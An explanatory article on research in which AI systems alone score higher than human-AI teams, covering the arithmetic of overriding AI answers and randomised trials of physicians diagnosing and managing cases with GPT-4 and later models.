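# Studies in which AI alone outperforms human-AI teams

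## What it means for a human-AI team to lose to the AI alone

In this research, a human-AI team is a person and an AI system that produce one joint answer. Usually the system makes a suggestion and the person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist might look at the software's reading of an X-ray before signing the report, or a judge might look at a risk score before deciding on bail. The system can be anything from a formula with a few terms to a large language model like the ones behind ChatGPT.

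Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, observe that most people who discuss human-AI teams expect them to outperform both the human and the AI alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two. Across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, they found that teams on average did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. In a growing number of experiments, that partner is the AI, so people perform better with the system than without it, but the system performs better still on its own.

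### Three arms

To measure the value of a human-AI team, researchers need to test three conditions: people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together. In the AI-alone condition, they score the system's output without any human changes.

Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of a set of cases correctly by themselves and 76% with an AI system. The system improves their accuracy, but a trial also needs an AI-alone arm to show whether the doctors' review improves on the system's answers. If the system alone would have scored 65%, the doctors are adding a great deal, but if it would have scored 92%, they are rejecting correct answers.

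Most benchmark claims compare the AI with people working alone, which shows which performs better but not what happens when a person sees the AI's answer before giving their own. Comparing the AI with the human-AI team isolates the effect of adding a person, but that person might have done even better without the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues excluded any paper that did not report results for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. They note that many researchers compare only the team with the person, which can be reasonable where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They are more concerned about studies of generative AI, which also tend to leave out the AI-alone condition even though the system might do the task better and faster than the crowdworkers in the experiment. Companies seem to leave out this comparison too. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro warns that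 many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work.

The three arms give two standards of success. H is the score of people alone, A is the score of the AI alone, and T is the score of the team.

- Augmentation: T is higher than H.
- Synergy: T is higher than both H and A. Some researchers call this complementarity.

When H < T < A, the team shows augmentation because it outperforms the human alone, but it still loses to the AI alone. The marginal value of human input is then negative, since it equals T − A, the change in performance from adding a person's judgement to what the AI would have done by itself.

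Synergy is a demanding test and in some ways a crude one. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property, which a team has if its error on a dataset is smaller than that of either partner alone, and lists what this definition ignores. Computing it requires knowing the right answers, so it can't help a doctor who is still deciding about a patient. Two very poor partners can pass by being slightly less bad together. A gain of a tenth of a point that took an hour of deliberation counts the same as a ten-point gain that took no extra time. The test also doesn't distinguish a team that falls just short of the AI from one that falls far short.

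### The fake hotel reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. The team was 14 points more accurate than people alone (augmentation) but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, so the marginal value of human input was minus 4 points.

For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They assigned 25 workers to each combination of three tasks and three conditions. In the review task, each person read 30 reviews of Chicago hotels and judged whether the writer had really stayed at the hotel. Half of the reviews in the pool came from sites such as TripAdvisor, and other Mechanical Turk workers had invented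 the rest.

The researchers used a mock AI, scripting its suggestions so that 22 of every 30 were right (73.3%), and told participants that it was 90% accurate. They concentrated the errors in two types of review. The mock system was right on 19 of 20 reviews from the general pool, but on only two of five very short reviews and one of five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Some participants saw no suggestions and some saw only the suggestions. A further group saw the suggestions plus a note on each of the ten reviews of those two types, giving the system's accuracy for that type.

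Unaided participants got 56% right, compared with 55% in the later retelling. Suggestions alone produced no statistically significant gain overall, but suggestions with notes raised accuracy by 6 to 22 points (95% confidence interval). Adding the midpoint, 14, to the retelling's 55% gives 69%, so the well-known team figure almost certainly comes from participants who saw the notes. In every condition, the average participant scored below the 73% they would have got by accepting every suggestion.

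Because the task had only two possible answers, participants could have done much better, scoring 26 out of 30 (87%), by following the system on the 20 general reviews and reversing its answer on the ten with notes. But those who saw the notes were no more accurate on these ten reviews than anyone else, and they improved mainly by following the system more often on the other 20. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know how to use the warning, since knowing that the system is often wrong about short reviews does not help much if one cannot judge a short review oneself.

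When the task was naming bird species, the interface and the mock system's scripted 73% accuracy were the same, but people scored 81% alone and 90% in the team, which is synergy. The notes helped here because people could act on them. Participants could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart without help, but those who saw suggestions without notes trusted them and did worse on the woodpeckers than those who saw no suggestions. Adding the notes eliminated that drop. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine. He and his co-authors present this as a hypothesis, and the experiment's remaining task shows that being the stronger partner is not enough to produce synergy. On satellite images, people scored about 90% alone, far above the mock system, and its suggestions made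 no significant difference to their overall accuracy.

These results may not generalise to doctors, who have more at stake than crowdworkers paid a flat two dollars with no bonus for accuracy. The false claim of 90% accuracy is less of a problem than it looks. If it had any effect, it should have made people more likely to accept suggestions, and accepting all of them would have brought the team up to 73%. The team fell short of that because people sometimes overrode the system.

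### The arithmetic of overriding

Take a person who reviews every answer the AI gives and may change it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person changes to right ones (corrective overrides), and *s* the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones (harmful overrides). Then:

team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *a*·*s*

This follows from counting the answers, so it holds whatever the person's reasons are, provided each case has one right answer and all cases count equally. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not change the total.

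With *a* = 0.90, the AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 100 wrong. A reviewer with *c* = 0.30 and *s* = 0.05 corrects 30 of the errors but changes 45 of the right answers to wrong ones. The team therefore gets 885 cases right, or 88.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points below the AI alone.

To the reviewer, this looks like conscientious work, since she caught nearly a third of the AI's mistakes and left 95% of its right answers alone. But she still makes the results less accurate than the AI's alone. The AI's right answers outnumber its wrong ones nine to one, so a percentage point of *s* lowers accuracy nine times as much as a percentage point of *c* raises it. To break even, she would have to spoil no more than 3.3% of the right answers, and that limit gets stricter as the AI improves.

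The reviewer's own skill at the task affects the team's score only through *c* and *s*. If she accepts every AI answer, both are zero and the team scores *a*. If she ignores the AI and answers every case herself with accuracy *h*, and the AI's errors are no harder for her than other cases, then *c* = *h* and *s* = 1 − *h*, and the formula reduces to *h*. If she substitutes her own answer on a random quarter of the cases, the team's score is a quarter of the way from *a* to *h*.

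Whenever the AI is the better partner, that last reviewer's team shows augmentation but never synergy, because an average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one. Synergy requires her to override selectively, so she needs some idea of which answers are wrong. The fake-review figures fit indiscriminate overriding quite well, since someone with 55% accuracy who replaced a bit under a quarter of the system's answers at random would score 69%. This does not prove that participants behaved that way, because three averages are not enough to determine *c* and *s*. A team that corrected four of the system's eight errors but spoiled about five of its 22 right answers would have scored the same.

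### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about a version of this question long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on whether trained clinicians forecast people's behaviour better than simple statistical rules do. In 1996 Grove and Meehl contrasted a formal method, which uses an equation, a graph or an actuarial table, with an informal one, in which a clinician reaches a conclusion "in the head". The methods differ in how they combine information, wherever that information comes from. A clinician's impression from an interview, for example, can be entered into an equation as a score.

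Across 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that the formula almost invariably equalled or beat the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. The formula was substantially ahead in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so it had no substantial lead in more than half of them. This result is weaker than its reputation suggests, but even a tie counts against the clinician, whose time costs much more than using a formula.

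A comparison of human judgment with a formula has two arms. Meehl also considered what a person should do when they can see the formula's output and are free to overrule it, and his example has become the standard defence of human review. An equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, so any sensible observer would overrule its forecast.

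The observer has private information, meaning something relevant that the person knows and the AI does not. In the override formula, this raises *c* and barely changes *s*, because the observer departs from the forecast only when there is a decisive reason to. Private information is the most straightforward way to achieve synergy.

Real broken-leg cases are rare and easy to recognise, but many of the reasons people overrule a formula are common and harder to recognise. A clinician may feel that a patient is different from others with the same test scores. Sometimes the feeling rests on a fact that the formula lacks. Often it rests on facts that the formula already includes, which the clinician is weighing a second time and less consistently. Both feel like insight, and the only way to tell them apart is to count how many of the formula's wrong answers the clinician corrects and how many of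 its right answers the clinician changes to wrong ones.

Whether people have information the AI lacks depends on the design of the experiment. In the fake review study, everything specific to a review was on the screen, so participants could add only their general experience of hotels and people. A doctor at a bedside may notice that the patient is short of breath, but experiments built on written cases don't measure the value of such observations. If she can type the observation into the system, though, the AI has it too, and there must be some other reason to let her overrule its answer.

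### What "AI alone" leaves out

"Alone" describes the moment of scoring. Before that moment people have done a great deal, and some of it affects the result.

The mock system scored 73% only because Cabrera and colleagues drew a third of the reviews from its weak spots; on the general pool it was 95% accurate. They would have preferred an overall accuracy of 90% but judged that this would make the task too long. A different mix of reviews would have changed the AI-alone score and quite possibly the size of its lead over the team.

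When the AI is a language model, people also write the prompt. In a test of diagnosis, the prompt may contain an organized summary of symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results. Someone had to examine the patient, order the tests and decide what to include, and the model's score benefits from that work.

Whether the team loses also depends on how people choose to score errors. Plain accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions a rare mistake can do enormous harm, and that a person who prevents a few such mistakes may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average. A reviewer who lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5% over 1,000 cases may be doing harm, or may be adding 45 trivial errors while preventing 30 grave ones. The three-way comparison can show which only if the researchers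 decided beforehand to weight errors by their consequences.

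## The GPT-4 diagnosis trial of 2023

In late 2023, doctors and computer scientists at several American hospitals and universities randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. They also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a median score of 74% for physicians without GPT-4, 76% for physicians with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Adam Rodman, a Boston internist who helped design the study, had expected chatbots to help doctors. "I was shocked," he says in The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report.

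### The physicians and the cases

The researchers recruited 26 attendings (fully trained doctors) and 24 residents (doctors still training in a specialty) through email lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Forty-four of the 50 worked in internal medicine, and the median physician had three years in practice. Twenty-nine used language models less than once a month, including eight who had never tried one.

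Each physician had one hour for up to six vignettes and was told to put the quality of the answers ahead of finishing. The control group could consult anything they normally used at work, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, except a language model. The other group could use the same resources plus a ChatGPT account. They got no training in it and did not have to use it on every case. Some did not use it on some cases, so the 76% is the result for physicians who had access to GPT-4, whether or not they used it.

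The vignettes describe real patients and came from a set of 105 used in a 1994 evaluation of diagnostic software. They had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers. Four physicians on the research team picked six, avoiding easy cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced phrases that would give a diagnosis away, so that "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

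The researchers have since released one of the six cases. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. He feels feverish and tired, and his blood tests show new anaemia and a build-up of waste products that the kidneys normally remove. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which bits of plaque break off an artery wall and block blood vessels elsewhere.

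A clinician had already gathered and written up these facts before a physician or GPT-4 read them. In *Can GPT-4 Improve Diagnostic Reasoning?*, an article for Stanford's medical school (Handler, 2024), trial co-author Jason Hom notes that the cases were structured and clean, whereas a doctor admitting a patient at 2 a.m. has to piece the story together from the patient, relatives and ambulance crews. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to read the trial as support for diagnosis without a physician. The physicians also had no information about the cases that GPT-4 lacked, since both read the same page.

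### What the scores measure

Goh and colleagues thought that accuracy alone was a shallow measure, so they adapted structured reflection, an exercise in which physicians write down the evidence for and against each diagnosis they are considering. Every answer had four parts:

- Three possible diagnoses, worth up to 1 point each.
- The findings that support each diagnosis and the findings that count against it, each worth up to 2 points.
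- A final diagnosis, worth 2 points for the best answer and 1 for an answer that was plausible or not specific enough.
- Up to three next steps, such as further tests, with 2 points for a completely correct response and 1 for a partly correct one.

The final diagnosis made up only about a tenth of the total score, and physicians could earn points for sound reasoning about a diagnosis that turned out to be wrong. GPT-4's score of 92% therefore does not mean that it diagnosed 92% of patients correctly. Press coverage often blurred this distinction. UVA School of Medicine's *Does Chat GPT Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* (2024) reports the scores as "median diagnostic accuracy" and quotes Andrew Parsons, a co-author of the trial, as surprised that adding a physician had "actually reduced diagnostic accuracy". The trial showed a lower score for written reasoning, which is related to accuracy but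 isn't the same thing.

A rubric like this may favour whoever writes more. GPT-4 fills in every box, while a physician with under ten minutes per case may stop writing once the answer seems clear. Jonathan Chen, the senior author, makes this point in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*, saying that people who feel they have the diagnosis may not "waste time or space" explaining the steps. He adds that experts often can't explain why a correct decision was correct. Some of the 18-point gap between the median scores of GPT-4 and the control group could therefore reflect how thoroughly each wrote out their answers.

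Two physicians scored each answer for correctness without knowing its source, which gives some protection against bias. They discussed any pair of scores more than 10% apart, and their agreement was good (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But chatbot prose is fairly easy to recognise, and Goh and colleagues do not report checking whether the graders could tell. For a later study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues converted lists of diagnoses from doctors and models into a common format before grading, then asked the graders to guess the source. The graders mostly answered that they couldn't tell. A similar check would have strengthened the GPT-4 trial.

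### The results

The physicians completed 244 cases, 125 with access to GPT-4 and 119 without. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases, the researchers estimated that access raised scores by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial therefore did not establish whether access to GPT-4 helped the physicians.

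The objection about thoroughness applies less to the final diagnosis, but the result there was similarly uncertain. Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better final diagnosis, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.8. They also spent an estimated 82 seconds less on each case, with an interval from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more. Stanford HAI and the University of Virginia both presented the time saving as a finding, but Goh and colleagues say in the paper that their data did not confirm any difference.

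GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the control group of unaided physicians (interval 2 to 30). People usually quote this figure, but it doesn't measure the marginal value of human input, T − A. The paper gives no interval for T − A, although Goh and colleagues describe GPT-4 alone as significantly better than both groups. The preprint, *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gives less heavily rounded figures that allow a rough estimate. GPT-4 alone scored 15.5 points above the control group and physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 1.6 points above it, so the marginal value of the physicians' input was about −14 points. If the uncertainty is similar to that of the published comparison, the range is roughly −28 to 0. The physicians probably lowered the score, but the trial doesn't provide a precise estimate of how much.

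### One chatbot, run three times

For the AI-alone arm, the researchers wrote a zero-shot prompt, which contained instructions but no worked examples, and refined it over several rounds. A physician on the team entered the prompt with each vignette and its questions in three separate sessions and left the replies unaltered. The graders received the resulting 18 answers mixed in with the physicians' answers.

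The interval is wide mainly because the statistical model treated GPT-4 as a single participant who had taken the test three times. Physicians differ in ability, and those differences largely average out in a group of 25 but can't in a group of one. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that scores would have a standard deviation of 16.2 points and that between 5% and 15% of the variance would come from differences between participants. At 15%, one participant with 18 answers should have an interval of about 15 points on either side, close to the 14 they reported. Running GPT-4 a thousand times instead of three would have narrowed the calculated interval only to about 13 points on either side.

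The interval is arguably too wide for comparing this particular system with physicians, because GPT-4 isn't a random draw from a population of GPT-4s. It is probably too narrow in another respect, because three answers to the same vignette are not independent evidence. GPT-4 may have been good at these six cases in particular, and rerunning them would not show this.

Brodeur and colleagues gave the same six vignettes to o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. Its median score was 97%, and its estimated lead over physicians with conventional resources was about 20 points, larger than GPT-4's. But it answered each vignette only once, and the confidence interval for that lead ran from −0.4 to 40.9 points, so the lead was not statistically significant.

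The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also exploratory. Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect an 8-point difference between the two groups of physicians, and they did not correct their secondary results for multiple comparisons. The p-value of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence on its own, and it would be unwise to rely much on the exact figure of 16 points. The direction is more believable, because the graders scored GPT-4's answers without knowing which group each answer belonged to, and o1-preview's results on the same cases were in the same direction.

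### Why access to GPT-4 helped so little

A physician who had pasted a case into GPT-4 and copied out its reply would probably have scored close to 92%. The researchers suggested several reasons why the physicians with access to GPT-4 scored so much lower, but only some of these can be tested with the trial's data.

The best-known explanation is that physicians treated GPT-4 "like a search engine for directed questions", as Chen told the New York Times after looking through the chat logs. They asked, for example, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction realised they could paste in the entire case and ask for a full answer. If that is right, most of the physicians never saw the answer that scored 92%, and the trial shows very little about how doctors respond to good advice.

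Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the trial's authors, used the logs to test this explanation in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*. They classified 95 completed cases from 22 of the physicians, along with 158 from a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. The categories were pasting in the whole vignette, pasting in parts of it, summarising it, and typing short queries. The team expected physicians who gave GPT-4 more of the case to score higher, but no approach was associated with higher scores. Pasting in the whole case was one of the two most common approaches, so it was less unusual than Chen's remark suggests.

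This is evidence against the search-engine explanation, but it isn't decisive. Physicians chose their own approach, and if they tended to paste in the cases they found hardest, that would hide a real benefit. The sample is also small, with 95 diagnostic cases split four ways. Still, if seeing GPT-4's full answer were enough, physicians who pasted in the whole case should have done noticeably better. They didn't, which suggests that much of the loss happened after the answer appeared on the screen.

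Siden and colleagues also interviewed 22 physicians, many of whom had thought about what to type. One assumed a whole case would "overwhelm ChatGPT". Another preferred to write a summary because pasting the case felt like outsourcing all the thinking. More training might have corrected the first physician's belief, but the second was choosing how to work.

Goh and colleagues put more weight on prompting skill. Language models are sensitive to how requests are worded, and the researchers had refined their prompt while the physicians had to improvise. The trial can't test this explanation directly because nobody in it received training. The nearest evidence comes from comparing physicians by experience. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 5 points (interval −7 to 16) among those who used language models more than monthly, and made essentially no difference among the rest (−0.5, interval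 −8 to 7). This is consistent with practice helping, but the intervals are wide enough that it may make no difference. Siden and colleagues also hoped to classify the wording of prompts, but gave up because they could not do it reliably from the logs. Wording may not explain the whole gap, since Handler describes the researchers' own prompts as basic, and some of the interviewed physicians pasted in the test questions along with the case, which gave GPT-4 much the same instructions as the researchers had.

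Rodman thought, from reading the logs, that physicians stuck to their first diagnosis. "They didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with," he told the New York Times. Testing this properly would require each physician's diagnosis before and after seeing GPT-4's reply, to count how often overriding GPT-4 helped or harmed the diagnosis. The trial collected only final answers. The logs show GPT-4's suggestions, so someone could count how often physicians rejected a correct one, but Rodman gives no number, and his explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

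Interviews with 22 physicians in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (Kerman, Siden and colleagues, 2026) make it more plausible that physicians in the trial rejected some of GPT-4's correct answers. The interviewees said they filtered the chatbot's output through their own clinical knowledge, and how far they trusted an answer depended on what they already knew. Physicians who do this can catch errors they recognise, but they also reject correct answers that conflict with their own mistaken beliefs, and those are the cases in which GPT-4 had the most to offer.

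### An old result

GPT-4 is now an old model, so the trial doesn't show how a current model would score, or how much a physician who uses one every day would improve or worsen its performance. Newer models have also been tested on real cases instead of tidy vignettes. Smithsonian Magazine reported in 2026 that o1-preview had outperformed physicians on real emergency-room records, though again only from written documentation. The trial's lasting influence has been on later research. *From Tool to Teammate*, for instance, took the gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it as the reason to build a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration and test it with clinicians in a new randomised trial.

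## Later trials of physicians working with language models

Later trials changed the conditions of the 2023 diagnosis trial by giving physicians a different task, a more structured way of working with the chatbot, or training. Three of the trials described here also tested the AI alone, and in each, it scored higher than the physicians using it. Its lead ranged from less than 1 point to 11.5 points, and only the 11.5-point lead was statistically significant.

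### Deciding on tests and treatment

A diagnosis usually has one right answer, but management (the choice of tests and treatment) often has several. Suppose a scan happens to show a 2 cm nodule in a patient's upper lung. An immediate biopsy makes sense for someone who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeat scans may suit someone who does not have long to live.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five management cases between November 2023 and April 2024. Siden and colleagues analysed the chat logs from this trial and its companion, the diagnosis trial. All the physicians could use their normal resources, and half could also use GPT-4. This time the physicians got basic instruction in using GPT-4, and a proctor was available for technical help.

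Physicians received each case in sections and could not change earlier answers when they learned new facts. In one case, a 72-year-old develops atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) after gallbladder surgery, and the physician has to choose the first tests, decide about blood thinners and plan the follow-up. A strong sample answer earned 21 of 23 points and a weak one earned 8. A panel of five physicians wrote each rubric and gave credit for every answer they considered reasonable, so a score of 40% is not a failing grade.

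Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, physicians without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the researchers estimated that access to GPT-4 added 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 0.9 points higher than physicians using it (interval −7.2 to 9.0).

The researchers call these last two scores comparable, but the trial did not show that they are equal. According to the interval, the physicians' input could plausibly have lowered GPT-4's score by as much as 9.0 points, more than the 6.5 points they gained from using it, or raised it by a useful amount, up to 7.2 points. To demonstrate equality, the researchers would have had to decide in advance what difference was too small to matter, say 3 points, and then find that the whole interval lay within 3 points of zero. This interval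 would meet that test only if 9 points were too small to matter, in which case the 6.5-point benefit of access would be too small to matter as well.

Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" also leads to a contradiction. GPT-4 alone did not differ significantly from the physicians who used it, or from those who did not (7.3 points, interval −0.7 to 15.4 for the latter). It would then equal both groups, although the two groups clearly differed from each other. The comparisons with GPT-4 alone are imprecise because the statistical model again treated it as a single participant, here with five answers per case.

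Still, the physicians did much better relative to GPT-4 than those in the diagnosis trial. Their estimated gain from access was 6.5 points out of a possible 7.3, compared with about 1.6 out of 15.5 in the earlier trial. The instruction and the task may have helped. The scoring may have helped too, because graders gave credit for good answers but deducted nothing for bad ones, so a physician could add a poor idea to GPT-4's list without lowering the team's score.

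The researchers assessed harm separately. One physician, who did not know which group had written each response, rated 7.7% of the GPT-4 group's responses as risking severe harm or death, compared with 7.5% of the other group's. To check whether GPT-4 had simply led people to write more, the researchers adjusted for answer length, which reduced the benefit from 6.5 points to 3.7 (interval 0.7 to 6.7). That may be an overcorrection, since an answer can be longer because it contains more good ideas. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case, but most of the benefit remained after adjusting for time.

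### A workflow that puts the whole case in front of the AI

In the diagnosis trial, some physicians typed short queries and never saw GPT-4's full answer to the case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure that made this much less likely. The researchers wrote a long set of instructions for a custom version of GPT-4, without retraining the model, and tested it with 70 clinicians, using the diagnosis trial's six vignettes and scoring scheme. A facilitator began each session by showing how to paste in the case. The researchers compared two workflows.

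When the AI went first:

1. The physician pasted the whole vignette into the chatbot.
2. The chatbot listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with the evidence for and against them, and suggested seven next steps.
3. The physician could question the chatbot about its answer and could also ask for a synthesis of its views and their own.
4. The physician wrote the final answers.

When the AI went second:

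1. The physician worked through the case without AI and wrote a full set of answers.
2. The physician pasted the vignette and those answers into the chatbot.
3. The chatbot, which had instructions to analyse the case for itself before considering the physician's answers, gave its own assessment and then a synthesis. This was a table of possible diagnoses showing whether each came from the physician, the chatbot or both, with a short critique of each.
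4. The physician could discuss the case further, then kept or revised the original answers.

Only the second workflow had the physician form an independent opinion.

Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. Everett and colleagues give the AI's score alone as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results. The 87% appears to be the mean and the 90% a rounded median, since they report a median of 89.5% elsewhere. The team scores are means, so 87% is the better comparison. The teams scored about 2 points lower than that when the AI went first and 5 points lower when it went second. The difference from the AI alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the two workflows, and it was too small to settle whether a gap of 2 or 5 points is real.

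The 75% is the score of physicians' first answers in the AI-second workflow, before they consulted the chatbot, not the score of a separate control group. Their improvement from 75% to 82% therefore includes any gain from simply reconsidering the case. The comparison between 75% and 85% is fairer because sessions were randomly assigned to a workflow. However, the physicians who scored 75% knew they would get to revise their answers, so they may have put less effort into the first attempt.

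With those reservations, the gains of 7 and 10 points are much larger than the 2-point gain in the diagnosis trial. Everett and colleagues credit the customised chatbot, noting that GPT-4 alone and the unaided physicians scored about the same in both trials. But the physicians in the new trial also had more experience with chatbots. Twenty-two of the 70 had never used generative AI or used it less than once a month, while 29 of the 50 in the diagnosis trial used language models that rarely.

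The synthesis may not have mattered much. It was optional in the AI-first workflow, yet physicians there scored at least as well overall, and 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. A simpler explanation is that all of them saw a complete answer before writing their own. This somewhat supports the idea that physicians in the diagnosis trial lost points by using GPT-4 like a search engine, though Siden and colleagues' analysis of the logs had made that idea less likely.

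Unlike the diagnosis trial, the AI-second workflow recorded physicians' answers before and after the chatbot's advice. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest. These are changes to the physician's answer, so they don't give the rates of corrective and harmful overrides, which count changes to the AI's answer. They do show that physicians accepted a good deal of useful advice and sometimes did worse because they followed the chatbot.

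The physicians' answers also influenced the chatbot. In a sample of 29 cases from each workflow, Everett and colleagues checked how often the chatbot's supposedly independent list contained all three diagnoses the physician had proposed. It did in 48% of cases when the chatbot had seen the physician's answers and in 3% when it had not. Repeating a correct diagnosis does no harm, but a second opinion is less useful if it repeats the first. This influence also complicates calculations about overriding the AI, which assume that its accuracy is the same whoever is using it, because a physician who types in a mistaken opinion may make the AI's answer worse before reviewing it.

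### Training the physicians first

Goh and colleagues had suggested that physicians in the diagnosis trial lacked skill with chatbots. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at LUMS university in Lahore, tested physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI tools effectively and recognising their mistakes. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* gives the results for 58 physicians in Pakistan, who diagnosed vignettes with or without GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

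Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it (interval 5.5 to 17.5). Because this whole interval is above zero, the result is much firmer evidence that AI alone outperforms the team than either trial with GPT-4 provides. The physicians using GPT-4o got about 70% of the improvement they could have had by copying its answers.

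Everyone in the trial took the course, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from training. Even after 20 hours of it, physicians did not perform as well as the system they were using.

According to LUMS, the physicians outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases. Qazi says that these cases involved red flags (warning signs of serious illness) and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Some of the 31% will be due to chance, because scores vary from case to case and the weaker partner sometimes scores higher. But if Qazi is right, a team could beat GPT-4o by changing the model's answers only in cases like these. The physicians' average was lower than GPT-4o's because they lost more in the other cases than they gained in these.

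### A newer model against teams using an older one

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the final version of the study that tested o1-preview on the six diagnosis vignettes. The researchers also gave o1-preview the five management cases. Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it. After adjustment, o1-preview scored 41.9 points higher than the physicians with GPT-4 (interval 31.8 to 52.0).

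Almost all of o1-preview's lead over the physicians comes from the difference between models, because the physicians were using GPT-4, which is much weaker. o1-preview also led GPT-4 alone by 41.0 points. The two leads differ by 0.9 points, the same small and uncertain difference between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it as in the management trial. No physician in the study worked with o1-preview, so the results don't show how involving one would have changed its score. A physician might have copied its answers and scored 89%, added something it had missed, or rejected many of its suggestions.

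Even as a comparison of models, o1-preview's 42-point lead is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues used the same prompt as the management trial, but different physicians graded the answers, and they may have been more generous. The rubric also favors longer answers, which in the management trial scored about 0.3 points higher for every extra 100 characters. At that rate, o1-preview would have needed roughly 14,000 extra characters per case to gain 42 points, so length probably explains only a small part of its lead.

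The researchers also tested o1, the full version of the model, on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Two attending physicians and o1 each listed up to five diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit, using the information in the record at that point. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom the list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

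| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, when the least information was available, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better physician about 42. By admission, the counts were 62 and 60.

These records were messier than the vignettes, but the two physicians, like o1, had only the text, so the comparison leaves out anything a doctor would have noticed at the bedside. Brodeur and colleagues also caution that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs immediate treatment and who can go home, and diagnosis is only part of that decision.

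This comparison had no arm in which physicians worked with o1 either. At triage, o1 missed 25 of the 76 diagnoses. A physician who saw its list might have caught some of those, but might also have rejected correct diagnoses in some of the other 51 cases. The researchers say they measured only the model's performance, so the study doesn't show how often either would happen.

The newer model, o1-preview, did not lead on every measure. Using a set of simulated patients, the researchers counted how many of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in each answer at triage. o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians. This is weak evidence because there were only 18 cases, but missing such a diagnosis is the kind of error that could justify keeping a human reviewer who lowers average accuracy.

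### What happens when the advice is wrong

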